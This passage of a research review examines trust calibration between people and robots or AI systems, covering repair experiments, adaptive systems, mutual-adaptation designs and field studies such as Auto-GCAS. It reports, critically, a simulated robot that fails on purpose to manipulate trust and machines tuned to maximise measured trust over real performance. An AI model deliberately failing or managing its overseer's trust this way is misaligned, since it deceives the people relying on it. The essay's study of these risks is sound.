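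People may also be right not to regain all their trust in a robot, because repeated failures can show that they expected too much of it at first. Esterwood sensibly concludes that a robot should master a task before it tries to win back trust.

For years, results on whether apologies repair trust were mixed. Esterwood and Robert (2022), in *Having The Right Attitude*, counted three studies in which apologies repaired trust and three in which they did not. In 2025 they pooled 22 studies, with 3,763 participants in total, that compared trying to repair trust with making no attempt. Hindi (2025), in *Study finds robots struggle to repair broken human trust*, reports that the overall effect was statistically significant but, in Esterwood's view, too small to matter in practice. Apologies and explanations worked best.

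The civilian result of Kox and colleagues now looks like one of the more favourable ones, because its eta-squared of 0.077 is slightly above the 0.06 that researchers conventionally call a medium effect. Even if the average effect is small, repairs could work well in some conditions and fail in others.

Timing may be one of those conditions. In *Timing is Key for Robot Trust Repair*, Robinette, Howard and Wagner (2016) tested apologies, promises and extra reasons to trust a robot in a simulated office evacuation. More people followed the robot when it attempted the repair during the emergency than when it did so just after its earlier mistake. That seems to conflict with the review cited by Webb and Hunt, in which prompt apologies worked better. But Robinette and colleagues measured whether people followed the robot at a particular moment, which can differ from a trust rating, and a recent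 message may have been fresh in people's minds at that moment.

More recent experiments have tested a wider range of repairs and failures. *A Robot Should Compensate for Its Mistakes* (2025) found that compensation worked best after repeated violations. For the drone, compensation might mean photographing the scene again so that the operator does not lose time. Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal (2026), in *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)*, studied how people's views of a robot depend on the type of failure, the sequence of failures and whether the robot shows that it is aware of them. Experiments with repeated failures are useful for testing a dynamic model because they can show whether the third failure hurts trust more than the first.

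### An explanation that may turn out to be wrong

A machine can also try to prevent a loss of trust by explaining itself before the outcome is known. In *The Journey or the Destination* (Kox, van den Boogaard and colleagues, 2024), 82 people followed a pre-programmed four-legged robot through a virtual military mission. They first completed a training mission in which the robot took the planned route across a bridge. In the main mission, it turned off towards a riverbed. It told half the participants that the river had dried up and that this route was faster, and said nothing to the others.

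Participants rated the robot's ability, benevolence and integrity four times in each mission, on a scale from 1 to 7. Right after the turn, they rated the robot that explained itself 1.2 points higher than the silent one. The difference was 1.0 just before the outcome and 0.8 after it. The robot that explained itself had also given routine updates during training, but ratings did not differ significantly there, so the extra communication alone probably does not explain the gap.

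For half the participants, the explanation proved wrong. The riverbed had not fully dried, the team ran into quicksand and the mission failed. At the end, these participants rated the robot 1.6 points lower than those whose mission had succeeded. But the effect of explaining did not differ detectably between the two outcomes (*p* = 0.445). People seem to have given the robot some credit for explaining itself even when its explanation was false. With about 20 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference, so a larger test would be worthwhile.

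The benevolence ratings show why researchers need a baseline. Before the robot left the planned route, people who would later see a good outcome already rated it as more benevolent than the other group did. The robot had behaved identically for both groups up to then, so chance differences between the groups probably explain the gap. Without the earlier ratings, a researcher would have attributed all of the final difference to the outcome.

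### Training teams to expect failures

*The Impact of Training on Human–Autonomy Team Communications and Trust Calibration* (Johnson, Demir and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment in which thirty teams of three flew a simulated drone and photographed targets. Two members of each team, the navigator and the photographer, were participants. They believed the pilot was a computer program, but it was a person in another room following a script.

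Ten teams received ordinary training, and ten received coordination training, in which the pilot set an example by sending and requesting information early. The last ten received calibration training. The experimenters told these teams that the pilot was still in development and prone to mistakes, and had them practise repeating a message when the pilot was slow to respond.

Each team then flew five 40-minute missions. The first had no planned failures, and the other four had two each. Some were failures of the pilot, such as not understanding messages for seven minutes, and others were equipment failures. Participants rated their trust after the first and fifth missions.

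Agreement with the statement "I trusted the pilot" changed differently across the three conditions (partial eta-squared 0.35). After the last mission, trust was higher in the teams with calibration training than in those with ordinary training (*p* = 0.002) or coordination training (*p* = 0.049). A longer questionnaire on ability, benevolence and integrity showed no significant difference in change between conditions (partial eta-squared 0.116, *p* = 0.214), but with so few teams, this test could have missed a real effect.

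Coordination training helped teams overcome more of the pilot's failures, but calibration training did not. Johnson and colleagues point out that only the pilot could steer the aircraft, so participants had to rely on it or give up. Better calibrated trust could therefore hardly have helped them overcome its failures.

Two ratings several hours apart also show little about how trust changed between them. Eight failures occurred in that time, the last a simulated cyberattack in which the pilot flew towards an enemy waypoint and sent deceptive messages. The final ratings may reflect that one event more than everything before it.

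Using a person as the pilot allowed the experimenters to stage failures on schedule, but it also limits what the results can show. The pilot followed a script and did not learn, so the experiment tested how people adapt to a fixed partner. A real agent might improve with practice, or fail in ways that no one would think to script and that people would find harder to notice. The pilot may also have unintentionally varied small things, such as the timing of replies.

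In 2024, another team paired participants with a fully autonomous agent in a virtual testbed to collect intensive longitudinal data, meaning many closely spaced measurements from each person. This approach needs no actor and shows in more detail how trust changes over time, but it makes failures harder to schedule. Researchers would also have to record what the agent did for each participant, because no two people would see it behave in exactly the same way.

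### When repaired trust is worse calibrated

Suppose a drone has been right 80% of the time, and its operator expects that to continue. Then a scratch on its camera lowers its reliability to 60%. After a run of errors, she expects it to be right 55% of the time. The drone apologises, and her expectation returns to 80%.

| | Operator expects | Drone's real reliability | Miscalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
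| Before the apology | 55% | 60% | −5 points |
| After the apology | 80% | 60% | +20 points |

Her trust has returned to its original level, which the usual standard counts as a complete repair, but she has gone from undertrusting the drone by 5 points to overtrusting it by 20. If she can label 70% of photographs correctly by herself, she was right to prefer her own judgement before the apology, and she will get 10 more labels wrong in every 100 if she now follows the drone instead.

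If an engineer had replaced the camera before the apology and restored the drone's reliability to 80%, the same 25-point rise in trust would have eliminated her undertrust. So we can tell whether a rise in trust improved calibration only if we know how reliable the machine is after the repair. The main experiments differ in how much they can show about this.

| Experiment | What the researchers controlled | What it can show about calibration |
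|---|---|---|
| Desai and colleagues, 2012 | When the robot became unreliable | Whether trust and use respond to changes in reliability |
| Kox and colleagues, 2022 | One right and one wrong piece of advice, and one with no known result | Very little, since three pieces of advice do not establish the drone's reliability |
| Kox and colleagues, 2024 | Whether the robot's new route worked | Whether people lower their trust when a choice turns out badly |
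| Johnson and colleagues, 2021 | The pilot's planned failures | Whether training changes trust in the same pilot, but not which level of trust is right |

Desai's design comes closest, because the experimenters knew when reliability fell and could see whether people changed how they used the robot. To express miscalibration in points, they would also have needed to measure people's expectations on the same scale as the robot's reliability.

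The rise in trust in the 2022 experiment may not have been justified. The drone blamed a faulty camera but did not claim that anyone had fixed it, so a careful listener might have concluded that the next floor was no safer. Civilians still trusted the drone more after hearing this. They may have assumed that a machine that can diagnose its fault can also correct for it.

*Trust violations due to error or choice* (2025) provides better evidence that people pay attention to the content of a repair message. A human or robotic partner led participants into a hazard, then explained either that it had failed to detect the threat or that it had knowingly chosen the fastest route despite the risk. The first explanation repaired perceptions of ability, benevolence and integrity, while the second repaired only perceptions of ability. The results were the same for human and robotic partners. It seems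 reasonable that participants still doubted the benevolence of a partner they had learned was willing to put them in danger. A researcher who judged repairs only by how much trust they restored would count the second explanation as a partial failure.

The same question applies to the small average effect in the 2025 meta-analysis. If the robots in those studies were no more reliable after apologising than before, a large effect might have been worse, because people would have regained trust in robots that had not improved.

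### Dampening

Dampening should ideally come before overtrust does any harm, but according to Kox and colleagues in 2024, most research on repairing trust in robots concerns what a robot does after an apparent error. The reasons are probably practical. A visible error lowers trust quickly, and the level of trust before the error is a simple target for repair. To study dampening, researchers must first create overtrust without letting people discover it, and they need to know the machine's real reliability to say how far trust should fall. Companies may also be less eager to pay for a message that makes people trust their product less.

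In the 2022 experiment, one of the two drones stated how certain it was, for example reporting a floor as clear "with 70% certainty". Civilians trusted the two drones about equally before the advice proved wrong (a difference of 0.04 points), but afterwards they trusted the drone that gave a percentage 0.43 points more. The percentage reduced the loss of trust without first lowering trust in the drone as a whole. In the military sample, this effect was not significant. People may have lowered their expectations only for that one message, which the experiment could have checked by asking them, before they entered the floor, how likely they thought it was to be safe.

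Johnson and colleagues also describe their calibration training as a form of dampening, but their results have a similar gap because they did not measure trust before the training. The difference they report between training conditions is in the final ratings, where trust was *higher* with calibration training. The training may have lowered expectations at first, making the later failures less of a shock. Trust ratings from before and just after the training would have shown whether expectations fell.

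A direct test of whether a warning corrects overtrust would start with operators who expect 80% accuracy from a drone that is right 60% of the time, and warn half of them. If their expectations fell to 62%, the warning would have worked. If they fell to 40%, the warning would have replaced 20 points of overtrust with 20 points of undertrust, and researchers who looked only for a decrease would count this as a greater success. Researchers should also give the same warning about a drone that is right 80% of the time. If trust fell as far, people would be reacting to the tone of the warning without learning anything about the drone.

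In *Robot Broken Promise?*, Nesset, Romeo and colleagues added warnings or promises to a robot's apologies for repeated failures. Apologies are meant to restore trust and warnings to prevent too much of it, so researchers who use both need a target level of trust to judge whether the combination worked.

### Whether goodwill softens a later failure

The theory of relationship equity predicts that accumulated goodwill makes a later violation less damaging. The work by Johnson and colleagues and the two Kox experiments measured trust but not relationship equity, and did not vary goodwill separately from the machine's behaviour in the task. Their results are therefore at best indirect evidence about this prediction.

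In the 2024 study, teammates' trust held up when the robot left the planned route and explained why. The explanation may have preserved their trust, but so may the goodwill the robot had built by keeping them informed throughout training. An experimenter could separate the two effects by adding a robot that gives friendly updates but turns without explanation, and another that stays silent until it explains the turn.

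Compensation is similarly ambiguous. A drone that makes up for a mistake performs a positive act, which should raise equity, but it also reduces the harm from the mistake. People might respond to the smaller loss without feeling more goodwill.

Comparing early failures with late ones would not be enough either. In the Beta model from the previous section, which has no term for goodwill, an operator who starts with totals of 8 and 2 loses 18 points of trust after one wrong label. If she sees 20 right labels first, the same error lowers her trust by only 8 points, because she has more evidence about the drone.

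To isolate the effect of goodwill, researchers could again vary small courtesies, this time between two groups whose drones have identical records. Before the drones make an error, researchers would check that both groups expect the same accuracy but that one feels more goodwill. Both drones would then make the same serious error. The theory predicts that trust in the considerate drone will fall less. It could also fall more, since people may feel more let down by a partner they had come to like.

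## Experiments in which the human and the machine both adapt

Most of the experiments on failure and repair used a scripted machine, so they could show how a person adapts to a machine but not how the two adapt to each other. Other researchers have built machines that estimate, for example, whether a person relies on them too much, and change their behaviour in response.

### Warning people who rely too much

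Okamura and Yamada (2020), in *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration*, had people inspect roads for potholes with a simulated drone. At each checkpoint, a person could let the drone inspect the road or look at the image herself. The system did not measure trust. It inferred overtrust when she chose the drone although she would probably have done better alone. To avoid reacting to a single slip, it gave a cue only if she had also made this choice at one or both of the previous two checkpoints:

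flag(*i*) = 1 if she relies on the drone at checkpoint *i* while her accuracy is higher than the drone's, otherwise 0

give a cue if flag(*i*) = 1 and flag(*i* − 1) + flag(*i* − 2) ≥ 1

This rule detects only overtrust that leads to a bad choice. Suppose the drone is right 80% of the time, the operator expects it to be right 95% of the time, and she would be right 70% of the time alone. She overtrusts the drone by 15 points, but relying on it is still the better choice, so she never sees a cue.

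The drone was right 90% of the time at the first six checkpoints. Then a thunderstorm began and the drone's accuracy fell to 50%, which an on-screen indicator showed throughout. Of the 194 online participants, 116 inspected enough checkpoints to be included in the analysis. One group received no cues, and each of the other groups received one kind of cue. The storm figures below cover the six checkpoints used to test whether the cues had an effect.

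| Cue | People | Inspected themselves, good weather | Inspected themselves, storm | Accuracy, storm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28 | 15% | 22% | 60% |
| Written warning | 29 | 17% | 63% | 72% |
| Falling tone | 22 | 20% | 42% | 65% |
| Red triangle | 18 | 11% | 37% | 62% |
| Drone with cartoon eyes | 19 | 20% | 37% | 62% |

Only the written warning ("This choice might not be a good idea") led to significantly more manual inspection than no cue. The group that saw it was also significantly better at telling roads with potholes from roads without them, although overall accuracy did not differ significantly among the five groups. The 12-point advantage in accuracy is still plausible. People who inspected the road themselves during the storm were right nearly 90% of the time, so raising manual inspection from 22% to 63% should add about 15 points. With only six checkpoints per person, such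 a gain could easily have failed to reach significance.

The system's task was easy because the experimenters controlled the weather, so the system could always identify when relying on the drone was a mistake. A real drone would have to estimate both its own accuracy and the operator's. It might also misinterpret an operator's decision to rely on it to save time. Okamura and Yamada suggest weighting the operator's accuracy by how willing she is to do the task herself.

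The comparison group received no warnings, so the experiment cannot show whether the warnings needed to respond to each person. Telling everyone at the start of the storm that the drone had become unreliable might have worked just as well.

### Planning around an estimate of trust

A robot can also choose its next action by predicting how that action will affect trust. In *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration*, Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2018) had a robot arm clear three bottles, a can and a wine glass from a table. Whenever the robot reached for an object, its human partner could let it continue or pick up the object herself. The team scored points only for objects the robot moved.

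| Object | Robot succeeds | Robot fails | Confidence at which letting it try breaks even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottle | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| Can | 2 | −4 | 67% |
| Glass | 3 | −9 | 75% |

The last column follows from the scores. Someone who gives the robot a 60% chance of success should let it move the bottles but stop it from touching the can or glass.

Chen and colleagues predicted people's choices by combining two equations fitted to data from 222 people online. One predicted how trust changes after a success, a failure or an intervention, and the other predicted how likely a person is to intervene at a given level of trust. The robot kept a probability for each level of trust from 1 to 7, updated these probabilities as the person acted, and chose the actions with the highest expected total score. This method is called a partially observable Markov decision process because the robot cannot directly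 observe part of the situation, in this case the person's trust.

The evidence that trust improved the predictions was weak. Including trust raised the log-likelihood, a measure of fit, from −156.40 to −153.37, but it also added at least three constants, because the model with trust has two for each kind of object instead of one. By a common rule of thumb, each extra constant should raise the log-likelihood by at least 1, so this gain of about 3 barely justifies them.

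The planning robot still did better with people. In an online experiment with 201 participants, it moved the bottles first and the glass last, while a comparison robot that ignored trust started with the glass. Teams with the planning robot scored significantly more points, and people intervened 31% less often on the glass and 54% less often on the can. An experiment with a real robot and 20 people also found higher scores and fewer interventions. However, a robot that always moved the bottles first might have done equally well, and neither experiment included one. Average trust ratings did not differ significantly between the two robots.

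Because the robot always succeeded in these experiments, more trust was always better. Chen and colleagues then simulated a robot that dropped the glass 90% of the time, so the person should intervene. If the simulated person let this robot move the can, the robot inferred that her trust was high and deliberately failed with the bottles before reaching for the glass. Chen and colleagues did not test this strategy with real people, although some of the data behind the equations came from people who had seen a robot fail.

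Deliberate failure also improves calibration on one task by worsening it on another. The model has a single trust value for the whole robot, so it cannot lower the person's trust in how the robot handles the glass, where doubt is warranted, without making her wrongly doubt how it handles the bottles. An operator who discovered that her drone had mislabelled photographs on purpose would also have good reason to question its integrity.

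### Later adaptive systems

A later experiment came closer to isolating the effect of adaptation. *Evaluating the Impact of Personalized Value Alignment in Human-Robot Interaction* (Bhat, Shi and colleagues, 2023) describes a simulated search for gunmen in which a software agent advised people whether to send in an armoured robot first. Sending the robot protected the person's health but took longer. One agent used fixed priorities. Another learned how much each person valued health relative to time but still based its advice on its own priorities. A third adopted the person's priorities. The second agent is a useful control because it learned the person's priorities without acting on them.

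When the agents started with no information about people's priorities, 24 participants gave the adaptive agent an average trust rating of 0.65, compared with 0.42 for the fixed agent and 0.45 for the agent that learned their priorities but did not adapt to them. They also followed the adaptive agent's advice more often. Team performance did not differ significantly, but a sample this small could miss a moderate improvement. In another experiment with 30 people, the agents started with a good estimate based on earlier participants, and all three received trust ratings between 0.71 and 0.73. People may therefore trust a fixed agent with suitable priorities as much as an adaptive one.

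*Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust* (Warmsley, Choudhary and colleagues, 2025) tested a system that adapts continuously. An image classifier prompted the person for help when its confidence in a label fell below a threshold, which started at 50%. The threshold fell by 5 percentage points when the person ignored a prompt and rose by 5 when the person stepped in without one. A later version used a predicted trust level instead. Eight people tried each version, all of them engineers or scientists at the laboratory that ran the study.

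Participants worked with two classifiers that were both right 80% of the time, but one was much better at detecting its own errors. With the first version of the system, people trusted that classifier about 34% more, and the team labelled 95% of images correctly instead of 90%. But both classifiers used the adaptive system, so the study shows the value of accurate confidence estimates, not of adaptation. The extra trust may also have been justified, because a classifier that requests help when it is likely to be wrong is more useful than another with the same accuracy.

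Other recent work covers parts of the problem. *Dynamic Trust Calibration Using Contextual Bandits* (Henrique, 2025) describes an algorithm that learns from context when a person should trust an AI. The algorithm raised reward scores by 10% to 38% on three datasets, but datasets cannot show how people would change their behaviour after seeing its advice. In *Learning to Trust* (2026), people learned within 50 trials to correct for an AI's misleading confidence signals, which shows how much calibration people can achieve when only they adapt.

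Research with language-model agents has reached a similar stage. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) studied 23 people and 16 AI agents in 24 question-answering games. It found learning effects over four rounds, but its sessions of about two hours were too short to assess long-term calibration. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), a study of decisions made with language models, notes that attempts to calibrate trust have had mixed success. None of these newer studies establishes that a person and a machine calibrated their trust in each other.

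### When the machine has to trust the person

The systems described so far estimate how much the person trusts the machine, or something close to it. A mutual model also needs the machine's trust in the person. *A Unified Bi-directional Model for Natural and Artificial Trust in Human–Robot Collaboration* (Azevedo-Sa, Yang and colleagues, 2021) uses the same model for both, defining trust as the probability that a teammate's capabilities meet the requirements of a task.

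As a simplified example, suppose the drone rates the operator's skill with foggy photographs as equally likely to be anywhere between 40 and 80. For a photograph that requires a skill of 50, its trust in her is 75%, because three quarters of that range lies above 50. If she then correctly labels a photograph that requires 60, the drone can raise the bottom of the range to 60, and its trust in her for the first photograph becomes 100%. A lucky guess would have the same effect, so a practical version has to allow for chance.

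Azevedo-Sa and colleagues tested the human half of the model in an online experiment with 284 people, where it predicted participants' trust across different tasks better than existing models did. They tested the robot's half only in simulation. Neither test shows what happens when a person and a robot update their trust in each other at the same time.

*Artificial Trust in Mutually Adaptive Human-Machine Teams* (Centeio Jorge, de Visser and colleagues, 2024) proposes a system in which the machine estimates a person's willingness to do a task as well as their competence at it. An operator may be able to read foggy photographs, for example, but dislike doing it. The machine uses both estimates to divide the work, explains its decisions, and learns from the results, with the person's reactions serving as new evidence.

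They also designed an experiment to test part of this system, but the paper reports no results from it. One person and one software agent would carry out two simulated rescue missions. In the baseline condition, the agent would divide the tasks without considering the person's preferences. In the second condition it would consider them, and in the third it would also explain the division before the first mission. Before the second mission, participants in all three conditions would see how the agent had divided the tasks and could change it. The first mission therefore gives the clearest test, because after it even the baseline group can influence how the tasks are divided.

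Because nobody has a ground truth for human trustworthiness, Centeio Jorge and colleagues would evaluate the system by team performance, satisfaction and the person's trust in it. These measures could favour an agent that gives people the tasks they like over one that judges their trustworthiness accurately. For example, if the operator enjoys clear photographs but is unusually good at foggy ones, giving her the clear ones might please her but waste her skill.

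Decisions based on artificial trust can also prevent the machine from correcting its estimate. If the operator labels several foggy photographs badly on her first morning, the drone may send the rest to someone else. She may have improved by the next week, but the drone will not detect the improvement unless it occasionally sends her a foggy photograph.

*Computational models of artificial and natural trust in robotics*, a 2026 review by Vinanzi, Romeo and colleagues, reports that research still concentrates on the human's side of trust rather than the machine's. *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (2026) introduces a benchmark that tests whether language models rely appropriately on imperfect partners. Researchers can use such a benchmark to test a machine's trust separately before putting the machine in a team where the person changes too.

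### When a person changes her plan and the robot changes its own

In *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy*, Nikolaidis, Hsu and colleagues (2017) studied a robot arm that people steered with a joystick. If a person steers towards the left bottle when the robot knows that the right one is a better choice, the robot can follow her or move to the right and see whether she changes her mind. In the model, she switches to the robot's apparent goal with probability α, which Nikolaidis and colleagues call her adaptability. The robot estimates α from her reactions to its recent movements.

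For example, suppose the team earns 10 points for the right bottle and 6 for the left, and loses 1 point for every step on which the human and the robot disagree. If α is 0.5, the disagreement lasts two steps on average, so insisting on the right bottle earns about 8 points and the robot should do so. If α is 0.1, the disagreement lasts ten steps on average, so insisting earns nothing and the robot should give way.

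In an experiment with 51 people, teams performed better with this robot than with one that always followed the person's preference, and people continued to trust it highly. *Mathematical Models of Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2017) attributes the improvement to the many people who adapted to the robot. It also reports similar results, with comparable trust ratings, in collaborative manipulation and social navigation.

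These results are good evidence that both sides can change their behaviour to a team's benefit, but weaker evidence about calibration, because the robot already knew which goal was best. If the robot had been wrong about the bottles, the most adaptable people would have been the easiest to lead to the worse one. People may also have switched for reasons other than trust. The joystick gave the robot information but did not move the arm directly, so some people may have changed their goal because resisting seemed pointless.

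van Zoelen, van den Bosch and Neerincx (2021), in *Becoming Team Members*, took a more exploratory approach. They designed a simulated rescue task in which a person and a virtual robot could adapt to each other, and looked for recurring patterns in their behaviour. Related work, *Identifying Interaction Patterns of Tangible Co-Adaptations in Human-Robot Team Behaviors*, defines co-adaptation as two or more parties changing concurrently in response to changes in the task or team. By this definition, an operator and a drone that both slow down in fog are co-adapting, even if neither responds to the other. A test of mutual calibration has to be stricter.

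### Depending on a teammate

How much teammates need each other may also affect calibration. In 2024, Verhagen and colleagues assigned 80 people to four kinds of simulated rescue team. In two, the person and a software agent acted separately. In one of the others, they could work faster together, and in the other they had to do everything together. The agent gave everyone the same scripted advice about approaching rain, and this advice was right, then wrong, then right again. The agent avoided areas the person had searched but did not respond to the person's trust.

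| Team | Trust after first advice | After wrong advice | After third advice | Correlation of trust with accuracy so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each can do everything | 3.91 | 3.24 | 3.69 | 0.42 |
| Each has separate jobs | 3.87 | 3.31 | 3.64 | 0.40 |
| Joint work is optional | 4.19 | 3.13 | 3.53 | 0.60 |
| Joint work is required | 4.14 | 3.01 | 3.73 | 0.69 |

Trust, rated from 1 to 5, did not return to its initial level in the two kinds of team that worked jointly. Verhagen and colleagues interpret this, together with the higher correlations, as a sign of more accurate calibration, but these teams also started with higher trust. After the third piece of advice, trust was highest in the teams required to work jointly, though the four groups did not differ significantly at any single point.

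Trust followed the agent's record more closely in teams that worked together, but the correlations do not show whether trust was at the right level. The agent's accuracy to date was 100%, then 50%, then 67%, so trust that fell and then partly recovered could produce a high correlation even if everyone trusted the agent too much. The groups also did not differ detectably in how appropriately they followed the advice. The experiment is useful evidence that a team's structure affects how people's trust changes, but it did not include the agent's trust.

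### How to show that adaptation is mutual

None of these experiments can distinguish mutual adaptation from every simpler explanation. A better design would independently vary whether the drone adapts to the operator and whether she can change her strategy. A fixed strategy could require her to check every third label regardless of what the drone does. An adaptive drone could still respond to her, such as by sending her the photographs she labels best. The table gives invented numbers of correct labels out of 100.

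| | Operator follows a fixed rule | Operator can change her strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Drone is fixed | 70 | 76 |
| Drone adapts | 75 | 88 |

The operator's adaptation alone adds 6 correct labels, and the drone's alone adds 5. If these effects simply added up, a team in which both adapted would get 81 right, but it gets 7 more than that. The extra 7 do not by themselves show that the operator and the drone responded to each other. Warnings at fixed times could produce the same pattern, because a drone's warnings are useless to an operator who cannot act on them.

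Researchers need a yoked group, in which each team receives the cues generated for another team, to test whether responding to the individual matters. Suppose one drone warns its operator at photographs 12, 31 and 58 because she has been accepting too many labels. A second operator sees the same photographs, labels and weather, and receives the same warnings at the same moments, regardless of how many labels she has been accepting. If the first group gets 88 labels right and the second gets 87, the warnings helped but responding to the individual hardly mattered. If the second group gets only 80, responsiveness probably accounts for most of the difference.

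Okamura and Yamada's message would confuse a yoked participant who had just made a good choice, but a neutral warning such as "The drone may be less accurate here" would make sense in both groups. Researchers should also include a group that receives warnings whenever the weather changes, since an adaptive system is hard to justify if this simple rule works equally well.

Even an advantage over the yoked group would not show whether the adaptive drone helps by giving each operator a suitable number of warnings overall or by responding to her from moment to moment. Replaying an operator's own warnings from an earlier session, on new but similar photographs, would keep the number suitable but remove the moment-to-moment response.

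Researchers can then test whether each party's change predicts the other's next change:

operator's change (next) = *a* × drone's change + *b* × operator's own change + *c* × change in the task + noise

drone's change (next) = *d* × operator's change + *e* × drone's own change + *f* × change in the task + noise

The operator's change might be in how many labels she checks, and the drone's in how often it warns her. In an adaptive team, both *a* and *d* should differ from zero. In a yoked team, *d* should be close to zero, because the operator cannot affect the drone. The terms for the task matter because fog could make the drone warn more and the operator check more without either affecting the other.

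If an engineer programmed the drone to respond, finding that *d* differs from zero mainly confirms that the software worked. It is still uncertain whether the operator responds to the drone's changes, and whether those responses bring her trust closer to the drone's actual trustworthiness. To establish that the drone caused her response, researchers could randomly add or withhold a few warnings and observe what she does next. They would also need to measure trust in both directions, because changes in checking and warning could come from workload instead.

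The unit of analysis should be the team. If 40 teams each label 200 photographs, there are 8,000 decisions, but decisions within a team resemble each other. With a correlation of 0.1 between decisions in the same team, a standard formula gives

8,000 / (1 + 199 × 0.1) ≈ 383

so a comparison between groups of teams has about as much information as 383 independent decisions would provide. Treating all 8,000 as independent would make chance differences look convincing. A yoked team also depends on the team whose cues it received, so researchers should compare the two as a pair.

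### Good results when both sides are wrong

Even a well-designed experiment can give misleading support to a model of mutual calibration if it measures only trust, agreement or stability. Suppose 70% of a drone's labels are correct, but the operator believes 95% are and accepts every label without checking. The drone's software counts each accepted label as correct. If its estimate of its own accuracy starts at 80% and moves a tenth of the way towards 100% after each label, the estimate reaches about 99% after 30 labels. If the software also bases its trust in the operator on how often she agrees with it, that trust rises too.

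Thirty of every 100 labels are wrong, but the team now looks excellent because trust is high and stable in both directions and the operator and the drone always agree. Nothing inside the team will reveal the errors. The operator doesn't check the labels, so she has no reason to lower her trust, and the drone counts every label she accepts as correct.

The first threshold rule that Warmsley and colleagues tested could make this worse in a team where errors stay hidden. Each time the operator ignored a request for help, the drone would ask less readily, and ten ignored requests in a row would lower the threshold from 50% to zero. The operator might then interpret the drone's silence as confidence. In their experiment, however, people saw a performance score and reviewed the classifier's label after every image, which would make such a spiral less likely.

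A machine can also raise measured trust without performing well enough to justify it. In simulations by Chen and colleagues, a robot programmed to maximise trust reached for the fragile glass first. Trust was lowest at the start, so the person was likely to step in before seeing the robot fail. This robot averaged −1.65 points, compared with −1.36 for the robot that maximised the team's score.

Perkins, Khavas and Robinette (2021) report similar preliminary findings from human participants in *Trust Calibration and Trust Respect*. In their online search game, people decided after each round whether to use a robot's results. When a robot that always lost points apologised and promised to improve, the number of people who used its results rose from 10 to 18. When a robot that always gained points warned that it would perform badly, the number fell from 23 to 13. Both messages moved trust in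 the wrong direction, though people began to ignore them after about two rounds.

Researchers can guard against this by evaluating a machine with at least one measure that it cannot observe or optimise. Test photographs mixed into the operator's normal work would work, provided that neither she nor the drone can recognise them. In the team with the 70% drone, 20 wrongly labelled test photographs would be enough to expose the problem, because the operator would accept all 20 labels.

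Lowering the drone's accuracy during the session would also expose a drone designed only to keep trust high, because its operator's trust would not fall.

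## Long-term studies of systems in use

The 2020 model by de Visser and colleagues describes trust that develops over months or years, but most experiments on trust last a few hours. Someone who works with a machine for a year will see its software change and hear about its failures from colleagues, and may stop using it. Field studies can detect these influences, but researchers seldom control them and often lose track of people who stop using the machine.

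### Fighter pilots and a system that takes the controls

Some of the best long-term evidence concerns the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto-GCAS), which briefly takes control of a fighter aircraft when it detects that the plane is about to hit the ground. The US Air Force introduced the system in September 2014 after decades of development (Lachance, *AFOSR Study Evaluates Trust in Autonomous Systems*, 2015). Pilots had resisted it fiercely despite its potential to save lives (ASASI, *Distrust of Automation*, 2021).

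Researchers from the Air Force Research Laboratory then surveyed and interviewed F-16 pilots in three yearly rounds between 2015 and 2018. Lyons (2021), in *Trust Research in AFRL*, summarises the results:

| Year | Surveyed | Interviewed | Trust | Activation rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 142 | 168 | Highly variable, moderate at best | About 10% |
| 2 | 100 | 131 | Moderate to high | About 20% |
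| 3 | 77 | 103 | Very high and universal | About 34% |

Lyons does not define the activation rate, but he links it to pilots' growing direct experience, so it is probably the share of pilots for whom the system had taken over at least once. If so, about two thirds of the pilots in the third year had never needed the system and still trusted it highly. They had heard about the pilots it saved. Giardina, in *711 HPW researches Human-Machine Trust*, counts four lives saved since 2014, and a video of the system saving a student pilot became well known among pilots.

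This is a problem for equations such as the Beta model, which update trust only from the successes and failures a person experiences. They would predict little change over three years for a pilot who has never had an activation. An experiment in which people work alone for an afternoon would not reveal that the equations omit other influences on trust.

Stories about saves are a poor guide to calibration, though, because a pilot also needs to know how often the system takes over needlessly or fails to act. Lyons notes that little was known about activations outside testing when the study began. In *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust*, Ho, Sadler and colleagues (2017) concluded from the first year's interviews that pilots generally trusted the system appropriately. They found that pilots showed healthy scepticism and tended to blame faults on hardware. Those attitudes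 are sensible towards a new machine, but researchers would have to compare pilots' estimates of the system's error rates with the real ones to show that trust was at the right level.

The rise in trust also has several possible causes. Over the three years, instructors added the system to the pilot curriculum, and pilots practised triggering its recovery manoeuvre themselves. Engineers used the study's findings to improve the system and had a fix for needless activations on the way. Without a comparison group, nobody can say how much each contributed.

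Pilots complained, researchers passed the complaints on to engineers, and the engineers changed the system that the pilots would then judge. This process resembles very slow mutual adaptation. But Auto-GCAS did not estimate pilots' trust, so the study does not test a model in which the machine itself adapts to the person.

In the second year, concern about needless activations grew while overall trust rose. Goodwill from the early saves may have softened the annoyance, as the theory of relationship equity predicts. Pilots may also have decided that a few unnecessary pull-ups were acceptable in a system that prevented crashes.

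### Three models applied to one small aircraft

*Flight Testing an Optionally Piloted Aircraft* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2025) reports on tests of a two-seat aeroplane that can fly with or without a pilot on board. Five of the seven authors work for Ribbit, the Canadian company that developed the aeroplane's autonomous flight software. The tests ran from 2021 to 2023 and produced about 200 hours of data on taxiing, take-off, cruising and landing.

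Nobody measured trust during the flights. Two test pilots and three engineers later watched cockpit videos alongside flight displays and graphs, and estimated how much they had trusted the aircraft at each moment, from 0 to 1. They also estimated a threshold, the level of trust they had needed to let the software continue. They drew on signs such as body language and the moments when a pilot switched off the autopilot.

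Wang and colleagues interpreted these curves with three models. One sorts the influences on trust into the machine's performance, process and purpose. Another separates a person's general disposition to trust from the effects of the situation and of learning. The third, IMPACTS homeostasis, which Hou helped to develop, predicts that the person will step in when trust is below the threshold.

The threshold was low during taxiing and rose during take-off, when the test pilot's hand hovered over the disengage switch. It was highest during landing. Trust grew slowly during cruising, when the software always held its course more precisely than the pilot.

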